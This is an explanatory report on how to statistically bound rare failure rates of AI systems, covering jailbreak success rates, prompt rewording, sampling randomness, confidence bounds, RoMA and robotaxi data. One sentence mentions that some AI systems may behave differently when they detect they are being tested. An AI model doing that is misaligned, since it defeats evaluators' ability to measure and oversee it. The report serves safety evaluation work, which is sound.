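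A failure probability can depend more on who uses a system than on the system itself. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chatbot's users, taken as a whole, get it to break its safety rules. It approximates this rate by multiplying the share of hostile users by the success rate of their attacks, assuming that ordinary users contribute almost nothing. If one attack in ten succeeds against a model, that model's rate is one in 10,000 when one user in 1,000 is hostile, and one in 100 when one user in ten is. A company could therefore report a low failure probability for a model that is easy to attack by assuming that few users are hostile.

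The domain also has to cover the different ways people phrase the same request. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 dangerous requests from an existing test set and wrote 20 versions of each, changing details such as capitalization and the wording of the instructions while keeping the meaning. They tested these on 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and an automated judge scored the 35,200 answers. The safety score, which measures how consistently a model refuses, varied by at least 5 percent across the versions for most models, and by as much as 20 percent for Mixtral 8x7B.

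Levy and Perl summarize this result as showing that leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent. That is inaccurate in two ways: the models were mostly small, and the percentages are ranges of an average score. If a new wording turned ten refusals into compliance and ten compliant answers into refusals, the average would stay the same even though 20 answers had changed. Individual answers may therefore be less stable than the range suggests, although some of the variation may come from the judge.

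Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators can't rely on benchmark scores to certify a model. They contrast such scores with crash tests, which work because engineers can infer from physics that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. No similar theory shows which wordings are harmless to a language model, so good results on some wordings don't guarantee good results on others.

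This is a strong argument against tests that use a single wording or a set chosen for convenience. It is weaker against a test that samples wordings in proportion to how often real callers use them, because testers can estimate an average failure rate without explaining individual failures. Such a sample is hard to get, especially for a new service with no callers yet.

### Where the chance comes from

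One call can fail and another succeed because the model's output varies randomly for the same prompt, because callers give it different prompts, or because its surroundings change. The original test of the advice line used the same description every time, so it measured only the random variation in output for that prompt.

A language model draws words or word fragments, called tokens, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

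A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with probability *q* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *q*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. Suppose the next word decides the advice, and at temperature 1 "call" has a probability of 90 percent and "rest" 10 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "rest" falls to 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2 percent. At temperature 2 it rises to 25 percent. A lower temperature makes answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so it never picks "rest" in this example. If another caller's words give "rest" a probability of 60 percent at temperature 1, the model always gives the bad advice at temperature 0.

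Temperature can have an enormous effect on the probability of rare answers. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues proved that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at temperature 0.4 and at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1. These are lower bounds from a partial search of the possible answers, so the true probabilities may be much higher. A certificate still has to specify the temperature, because a test result at one temperature may not hold at another.

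Larsen measured how random choices affected responses to 876 harmful requests, using four small models, four temperatures and five runs at each temperature. The judge's verdict changed between runs for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, verdicts differed among the five runs for an average of 19.4 percent of requests. At temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, they still differed for 7.8 percent.

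Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text. But the models' answers also varied. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text in all five runs for 73 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of addition. The tiny difference in rounding can then change which of two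 almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge.

The number of other people using the service can therefore change the advice a caller gets, even at temperature 0. Engineers can prevent this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Without it, tests run only at night on idle servers don't sample the conditions of a busy afternoon. The surroundings also include noise on the line, software updates and any documents the system looks up. Some systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

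### What an average can hide

For a prompt *x*, let *pₓ* be the probability that the system fails on it. The overall failure probability *p* is the average of *pₓ*, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts. One system fails on each of them once in 1,000 runs, while another always fails on one prompt and never on the other 999. Both have a failure probability of 0.1 percent.

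These systems pose different risks. A caller who gets bad advice from the first system and phones again with the same words will almost certainly get good advice, whereas the second system will give the same bad advice every time. An attacker who discovers the failing prompt can also publish it, and it may then become far more common than one in 1,000.

The variance of a single trial, a measure of how unpredictable its result is, separates the two cases:

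*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pₓ*(1 − *pₓ*) + variance of *pₓ*

The first term on the right comes from random choices on a fixed prompt, and the second from differences between prompts. The second term is zero for the first system, and the first term is zero for the second system. We can therefore learn a lot about the first system by running one prompt many times, but almost nothing about the second.

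Real systems show both patterns. In Larsen's tests, full compliance with harmful requests averaged less than 10 percent, but requests for copyrighted text succeeded 46 percent of the time. For half of the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced full compliance at least once, a user would need on average no more than about two attempts to get a harmful answer.

The forum post *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports a more extreme case. One published test prompt about insider trading reliably triggered unsafe behaviour in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, although both models refused many reworded versions almost every time. Testing only that prompt would greatly overstate the failure probability, while leaving it out would miss the problem.

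Larsen argues that one run per prompt isn't enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single run matched the majority verdict over all 20 runs for 92.5 percent of prompts. Repeated runs matter when testers want to know which prompts are dangerous. If they only want the average across prompts, one run on each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts gives a better estimate than ten runs on each of 100. A regulator who wants to limit both the average and the worst prompts needs to ask for a test with many random prompts and a test with repeated runs of each prompt.

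### The exposure unit

A tiny failure probability per query can become a near-certainty over a year of heavy use. If each query fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one failure in *n* queries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, the probability of at least one failure in *n* independent queries is close to 1 − e^(−*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. With *p* = 10⁻⁹ and a billion queries, *np* = 1 and the probability of at least one failure is about 63 percent. With three billion queries it is about 95 percent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur regularly once a model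 is in wide use.

Converting between units requires an assumption about usage. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who each send ten queries a day, and each query fails with probability 10⁻⁹.

| Exposure unit | Number of queries | Expected failures | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1 billion |
| One user for a year | 3,650 | 3.65 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1 in 274,000 |
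| All users for a year | 365 billion | 365 | Practically 100 percent |

The company could truthfully say that each user has a 1 in 274,000 chance of experiencing a failure in a year, while the regulator could expect about one failure a day across all users. If the regulator wanted no more than a 1 percent chance of any failure among all users in a year, the limit per query would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. For the advice line, which takes 2 million calls a year, the same requirement would mean a limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per call.

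The formula is only valid if failures are independent. Some prompts can cause failures more often than others, as long as each query is drawn independently at random from the operating domain. But when many queries share a cause of failure, such as a faulty update or a prompt that people copy from one another, failures come in clusters. The expected number of failures is still *np*, but the probability of at least one is lower than the formula gives, and a year with any failures may have thousands.

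The clearest case is System B from the earlier example, with its 1 percent chance of a defect that makes every call fail. Over 1,000 calls, the formula would give a 99.996 percent chance of at least one failure, but the correct figure is still 1 percent.

Repeated attempts also make a false alarm by the judge more likely. One attack that *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even if the model never failed, a judge that wrongly flagged each answer with an independent probability of 0.1 percent would flag at least one of 10,000 answers with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The study finds that false alarms account for an especially large part of this kind of attack's reported success.

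Levy and Perl's worked example shows how easily units get confused. They set δ for the braking camera at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but their test measures the probability that the system misreads an altered image, and they compare the two numbers without converting them. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as an independent failure, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean about one failure per 10,000 hours, roughly 100,000 times the permitted rate. But consecutive images are similar, and a car may brake correctly despite misreading one. A valid conversion would therefore require knowing how many misread images in a row cause a braking failure and how often such runs occur.

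## Proving an upper bound by testing

Three bad answers in 100 test calls suggest that the advice line fails about 3 percent of callers who use that description, but the true failure probability may be higher. A system that fails on 5 percent of such calls would produce three or fewer failures in 100 about a quarter of the time. A regulator who has set δ at 5 percent therefore can't certify the line on this evidence. The regulator needs an upper bound, a value high enough that a worse system would rarely have done so well in the test.

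Every such bound δ on the failure probability has a confidence level, written 1 − α, where α limits how often the testing method gives a bound below the true failure probability. If testers repeatedly use a method with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of their bounds will be too low. If a test certifies at most one failure in a billion at 99 percent confidence, a system just over that limit still has up to a 1 in 100 chance of passing by luck.

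The confidence level isn't the probability that a particular system is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, points out that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the calculated range or it doesn't. The share of false certificates also depends on which systems companies submit. Suppose they submit 100 systems just over the limit and ten nearly perfect ones. At 95 percent confidence, about five of the bad systems and all ten good ones pass, so about a third of the certificates are false.

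### Tests without a failure

A system with failure probability *p* gets through *n* independent calls without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a clean run, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to α:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so upper bound = 1 − α^(1/*n*) ≈ ln(1/α) / *n*

At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. This is known as the "rule of three." At 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

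Solving for *n* gives the length of the test:

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ ln(1/α) / δ

If δ is 1 percent, testers need 299 clean calls for 95 percent confidence and 459 for 99 percent. That increase in confidence takes only about 1.5 times as many calls, whereas a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many.

A zero-failure test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A system with a failure probability of 0.5 percent, half the limit, passes the 299-call test only 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a system would have to fail on no more than about one call in 5,800.

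Companies may be tempted to repeat the test until their system passes. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 attempts if each uses fresh calls. The regulator therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

### Tests with some failures

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests in which the system sometimes fails. If testers see *x* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result that good or better has probability α:

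Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail. For three failures in 100 calls, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 7.6 percent. For 30 failures in 1,000 calls, the estimate is still 3 percent but the bound falls to about 4 percent, which would satisfy a δ of 5 percent.

Nazeri and colleagues apply a two-sided version to language models. It splits α equally between an upper and a lower bound, and for three failures in 100 it gives a range of 0.6 to 8.5 percent. A regulator who only cares about the upper bound on the risk can assign all of α to it and get a smaller one from the same data.

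A longer test that allows a few failures is more likely to pass a good system. For a δ of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, testers can allow no failures in 299 calls, one in 473 or three in 773. The system with a failure probability of 0.5 percent passes the longest of these tests 46 percent of the time, about twice as often as it passes the shortest. But testers must choose the plan in advance. If they extend the test whenever the system fails, a bad system gets extra chances to pass.

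### One failure in a billion

Clopper–Pearson requires trials that either fail or succeed. Hoeffding's inequality also covers trials that produce any number between 0 and 1, such as the share of altered copies of a photograph that a camera misreads. It limits how far the average of *n* independent results can fall below the true average:

probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by *t* or more ≤ e^(−2*nt*²)

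If every result is zero, the upper bound at confidence 1 − α is √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*)). To lower the bound to δ, testers need *n* = ln(1/α) / (2δ²) tests.

| Acceptable level δ | Clean trials at 99% confidence, exact binomial method | Clean trials at 99% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
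| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it allows for the widest possible variation in results, with half at 0 and half at 1. Results vary far less when failures are rare, but this does not reduce the number of trials the formula requires. At a million trials a second, testing for the one-in-a-billion limit would take 77 minutes with the exact method and about 73,000 years with Hoeffding's inequality.

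Both figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the operating domain. A billion images from one drive on a sunny afternoon contain far less information than a billion images from separate journeys, and no formula can recover the missing information.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage certificate in April 2026. In Stage One, the authority that sets δ also sets a "perturbation domain" ε, the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare these decisions to setting a speed limit. In Stage Two, the developer calculates the upper bound with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. A significant update or a change of domain requires a new test.

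Separating the two stages makes it harder for a company to choose the limit after seeing the results. A draft standard from ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, has a similar rule for one family of statistical tests of neural networks. Testers must set a "critical probability" beforehand, and the network passes if its estimated probability of violating the requirement is below that value, which the draft doesn't specify. The draft also warns that these methods, unlike some formal proofs, are "not sound", meaning they can't guarantee their conclusions.

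### How RoMA tests one input

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a tool for classifiers, which are networks that give each label on a fixed list a confidence score. RoMA estimates how often small random changes to one input would cause a confident error. It has four steps:

1. Testers choose an image and make about 1,000 altered copies, changing each pixel by no more than ε.
2. They run every copy through the network and record the highest score that any wrong label receives.
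3. They use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, a Box–Cox transformation replaces each score *s* with (*s*^λ − 1)/λ, where software chooses λ to bring the scores closer to a bell curve. If the new scores also fail the check, RoMA returns no result.
4. They calculate how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a threshold for a confident error, such as 60 percent. The normal curve then gives the probability that another random copy would cross the threshold.

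In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-label scores have an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. RoMA therefore estimates a 4 percent failure probability for this image.

RoMA needs few samples because, unlike a simple count of failures, it uses how close each copy came to failing. It can therefore estimate a tiny failure probability even if none of the 1,000 copies failed, provided the bell curve is still accurate far beyond the observed scores.

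The threshold also affects what counts as a failure. RoMA does not count errors with confidence scores below 60 percent, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. That makes sense for a radiologist with time to look again, but an emergency brake may have to act before a driver could respond to a warning.

### How gRoMA covers a whole category

A certificate has to cover more than one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a category such as "airplane". Testers draw representative images of the category, run RoMA on each one the network classifies correctly, and average the results. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far this average might be from the true average.

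Levy and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images for each of ten categories. The average robustness scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes, and testing each category took less than 21 minutes. The airplane images all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, so a certificate for "airplanes" based on them would apply only to A320s. The developers expected this choice of images to produce a high score.

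Levy and colleagues allowed an error of 5 percentage points, which is far larger than the failure rates. Even the airplane result therefore shows only that the failure probability is below about 5.1 percent, or about 50 million times a δ of 10⁻⁹.

Even the 5-point margin depends on a questionable use of Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that no result can exceed. A probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and with those limits the inequality allows up to a 61 percent chance that an average over 100 images overstates robustness by 5 points or more. Levy and colleagues give a chance below 0.16 percent for every category because they used much narrower limits, five standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from the images themselves. They justified this by assuming that the scores were normally distributed. But a few images with very poor scores could lie far outside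 those limits, and a small sample may not contain any of them.

gRoMA also leaves out the images that the network gets wrong before anyone alters them. The classifier had a test accuracy of 93.7 percent, so it misclassified more than 6 percent of ordinary test images. None of these errors lowers the robustness score. If Levy and Perl's braking system failed to recognise a pedestrian in a clear, unaltered image, their test would skip that image, although this is exactly the sort of failure the regulator wants to limit.

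### How accurate the estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that calculates a network's failure probability exactly. Exact Count keeps dividing the space of possible inputs until every region is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's results were within 1 percentage point of the exact ones. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour.

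These networks failed on between 10.6 and 95 percent of inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare failures. RoMA underestimated the failure probability in four of the six cases. For the most reliable network, it gave 9.6 percent instead of 10.6 percent. An error of 1 percentage point is acceptable at that failure rate, but it is 10 million times as large as a limit of 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl cite small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft as an example of systems an exact method can handle. In the 2025 study, however, Exact Count did not finish any of the five collision-avoidance tests within 24 hours. RoMA finished in under 16 minutes and gave robustness scores of 97 to 99 percent, but nobody knows how accurate those scores are.

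The same study tested language models that label film reviews as positive or negative. When testers replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 75 to 82 percent of the reviews, depending on the model. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after the Box–Cox transformation. The robustness estimates were still close to the results of an exhaustive test of every single-character change. The estimates for the two models were 94.44 and 93.94 percent, and the exhaustive test gave 94.61 and 93.84 percent.

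Levy and Perl present the largest gap, 0.17 percentage points, as evidence that the method can be accurate without a normal distribution. But these models failed on about 6 percent of the altered sentences, a rate high enough to measure by sampling without assuming a normal distribution. The gap is also 1.7 million times the limit Levy and Perl propose for the braking system.

### Why the far end of the curve matters

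On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above it. The curve between that score and six standard deviations is an extrapolation, which the Anderson–Darling test cannot check because there is no data in that range.

Small errors also have large effects at that distance. If testers underestimate the standard deviation by about 5 percent and calculate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the true probability is more than five times as high. With a 10 percent underestimate, it is about 25 times as high. An error of 5 percent isn't unusual with 1,000 samples, since the typical error is about 2 percent.

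Errors in the shape of the curve may be worse. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve except for one alteration in a million, which makes the network confidently mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99.9 percent chance of missing every such case. RoMA could then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true one is 10⁻⁶. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a "narrow but catastrophic" weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified.

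Of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz tested in the original study, only 1,282 produced normal scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA gave a result for 82 percent of cases in one experiment and about 90 percent in another. For the remaining cases, Levy and Katz suggest taking more samples or choosing other images. Choosing other images is risky for certification, because the images that RoMA can't handle may be those on which the network behaves most erratically.

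### The braking example

For their automatic braking system, Levy and Perl divide the total permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. They multiply the share of driving time affected by each condition by the failure probability under that condition, and the sum of these products must not exceed δ. Suppose glare affects 10 percent of driving time, scratches 1 percent and noise all of it. The regulator could then permit failure probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁹ with glare, 2 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with noise, which add up to the limit of 10⁻⁹ when weighted by driving time.

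The example still lacks a conversion from the limit per hour to a limit per image, for which Butler and Finelli provide a formula. If *P* is the permitted probability of failure over *t* hours and the system receives *K* inputs an hour, then

permitted probability per input = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*K* × *t*)

A camera that takes 30 images a second would need a failure probability below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image, assuming that images are independent and every misread image counts as a failure. A zero-failure test at 99 percent confidence would take about 500 trillion images. Levy and Perl recommend calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require far more.

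The case study describes the procedure but doesn't report any test images, measured failure rates or calculated bound. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and say that a full validation would require a real deployed system. The case study therefore can't support their conclusion that the procedure, applied to a braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate".

They also acknowledge that their certificate covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks. They propose that a monitor in the car detect conditions outside the tested domain, such as extreme weather, and switch to a safe fallback like stopping. They add that a test based on Hoeffding's inequality may reject systems that are safe enough, and that industry has not yet adopted either tool.

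If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the domain until they are, or testing every possible input. Testing every input is feasible for single typing errors in a fixed set of sentences, but not for a large network with a vast range of inputs. Narrowing the domain can produce a valid certificate that leaves out inputs the system will receive in use. For example, a company could test its system on similar words instead of typing errors, but its users would still make typing errors. Levy and Perl recommend marking the excluded inputs as uncertified, and they call for research into methods that don't assume a particular distribution.

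Such methods already exist for less extreme limits. The health regulator could keep the two-stage structure, set δ at 1 percent and require 299 calls without a failure on a representative sample of heart-attack cases. This test works for free text as well as classifiers and does not assume a bell curve.

### Why extreme reliability is so hard to demonstrate

The difficulty is older than modern AI. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

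Reliability growth models don't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent of inputs after six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last.

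Their calculations include an exception that matters for AI. A system that receives only one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. They set this case aside because flight computers handle many inputs a second. The advice software is closer to this case, since testers can run many copies at once and complete calls much faster than real callers could make them. If 10,000 copies each completed one call a second, they would finish 4.6 billion calls in about five days.

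The harder problem is finding 4.6 billion independent, realistic calls and a judge accurate enough to mark them. Methods that steer testing towards likely failures can reduce the number of calls, but they still need a reliable judge.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through degrees of belief. Their observer starts with almost no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then

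*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To justify a 50 percent chance of running another billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini add that this is probably optimistic, because no two software projects are really alike.

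Fixing a fault may introduce a worse one, so a long record without failures before the fix doesn't automatically count as evidence that the repaired system is safe. The same applies to an AI model after further training, which can alter behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change.

### What robotaxis have shown

Self-driving cars offer the best public data on how long such evidence takes to collect. Kalra and Paddock used the US traffic death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence by the zero-failure formula, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

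Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing any improvement at 95 percent confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the 77 per 100 million miles reported for human drivers.

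Robotaxis have since covered distances that looked impractical in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Both figures include crashes that other people caused.

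Waymo (2026) reported a 94 percent reduction in serious crashes over its first 220 million miles. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about 48 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. With three events, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 7.8, or 16 percent of the human figure. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the data support a reduction of at least 84 percent if the human benchmark is correct.

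The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, confidence that its rate is lower would be just under 95 percent. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Alvarez, so it can drive another 275 million miles in about 16 months. Reaching 11 billion miles at that pace would take more than 50 years.

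The result also applies only to certain kinds of road. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't extend the result to motorways or country roads. Waymo has also updated its software, so no single version has driven all those miles.

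Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so the evidence couldn't have been a condition for the first licence. Kalra and Paddock expected this problem and recommended pilot schemes, with rules that change as evidence accumulates. A regulator could do the same for the advice line by starting with a few hundred calls a week under a nurse's supervision and tightening the upper bound before allowing wider use.

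### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine test results with earlier evidence. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires an assessor to state, before testing, how likely each possible failure probability is. Few people can do that honestly, and small differences in the answer can change the result. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent". The analysis then uses the set of beliefs consistent with those statements that makes the system look worst.

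Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that *p* is no higher than some value *e*, which is below the regulator's limit δ. In the worst case, *p* is exactly *e* with probability θ and just above δ with probability 1 − θ. These are the beliefs that clean tests do least to improve. After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

probability that *p* ≤ δ = θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)ⁿ]

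Suppose the assessor of the advice line is 90 percent sure that it fails on at most 0.1 percent of heart-attack calls, and the limit δ is 1 percent. After 83 calls without a failure, she can be 95 percent sure that the line meets the limit, and after 265 she can be 99 percent sure. The classical tests needed 299 and 459 calls to reach the same percentages, but those are confidence levels, whereas hers are probabilities that this particular system is safe enough.

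Extreme limits are still hard to prove with this method, because the number of trials needed is small only if the assessor is almost convinced before the test begins. For a δ of 10⁻⁹, an assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that *p* is at most 10⁻¹⁰ needs about 2.7 billion clean trials to become 99 percent sure that *p* is at most δ. If she starts out 98 percent sure, she needs about 780 million.

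The initial belief must also be that *p* is at most some value lower than the limit δ. If she is 90 percent sure only that *p* is at most δ, then in the worst case clean tests never raise her confidence, because *p* might be exactly at the limit or just above it, and no realistic test could distinguish the two.

So the method depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would justify that figure if the developer had made eight similar systems and shown that every one failed on no more than 0.1 percent of calls. Showing this for one system takes about 3,000 calls without a failure, by the rule of three, so the earlier evidence would require about 24,000. A hospital group with years of records from previous versions might have them. The developer of a new kind of model would not, and its assessor would have little basis for being 90 percent sure.

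## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Counting failures is an inefficient way to estimate the probability of a rare one, because almost all test calls end in acceptable answers. If testers run *n* calls on a system with failure probability *p*, they expect *np* failures, and the typical error of their estimate is about 1/√(*np*) of the true value. Reducing the typical error to 10 percent therefore takes about 100/*p* calls, which is 10 million for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and 100 billion for 10⁻⁹. If testers make far fewer than 1/*p* calls, they usually see no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

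Testers have three main alternatives to plain sampling. They can sample from an altered system that fails more often and correct for the alteration, split the rare event into a chain of more likely ones, or extrapolate from near misses. All three can estimate probabilities far lower than plain sampling can, but none of them alone produces the upper bound required for a certificate.

### Importance sampling

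In importance sampling, every answer *y* from the altered system gets a weight. This is its probability under the original system, *P*(*y*), divided by its probability under the altered one, *Q*(*y*). The failure probability of the original system is the average weight over all the answers, with acceptable answers counted as zero:

*p* = E[*f*(*y*) × *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)], with *y* drawn from *Q*

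As before, *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This method suits language models because they compute a probability for each possible next token, so testers who can see those probabilities can calculate the weights exactly.

Suppose an improved advice line, given one description of a heart attack, recommends rest nine times in a million and an antacid once in a million, so the probability of a bad answer, *p*, is 10⁻⁵. Engineers build an altered version that gives one of these two bad answers half the time, and run it 1,000 times.

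| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 runs | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 45% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 450 | 0.009 |
| Antacid | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 0.001 |
| Acceptable | 99.999% | 50% | About 2 | 500 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct figure of 10⁻⁵. The typical error is about 3 percent. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to be as accurate.

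Now suppose the altered version recommends an antacid half the time but still recommends rest only nine times in a million. Each antacid answer has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 500 of them give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. About 99 tests in 100 would give roughly this estimate. In the other, a single recommendation to rest, with a weight of 1, would raise the estimate to about one in 1,000, 100 times the true value. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates average out to the correct figure over very many tests, but a regulator who sees only one test will almost certainly see a figure that is far too low.

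Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, they picked 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two forms of importance sampling, which altered the inputs and not the model, gave better estimates than two forms of extrapolation, and all four beat plain sampling. However, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if its search finds no inputs that trigger the event.

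Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They penalised the copy for departing from the original's behaviour so that it wouldn't produce mostly a few versions of the event. They tested this on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were harmless stand-ins for failures, such as a certain token appearing somewhere in a short answer, so they could calculate accurate reference probabilities from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the event to happen.

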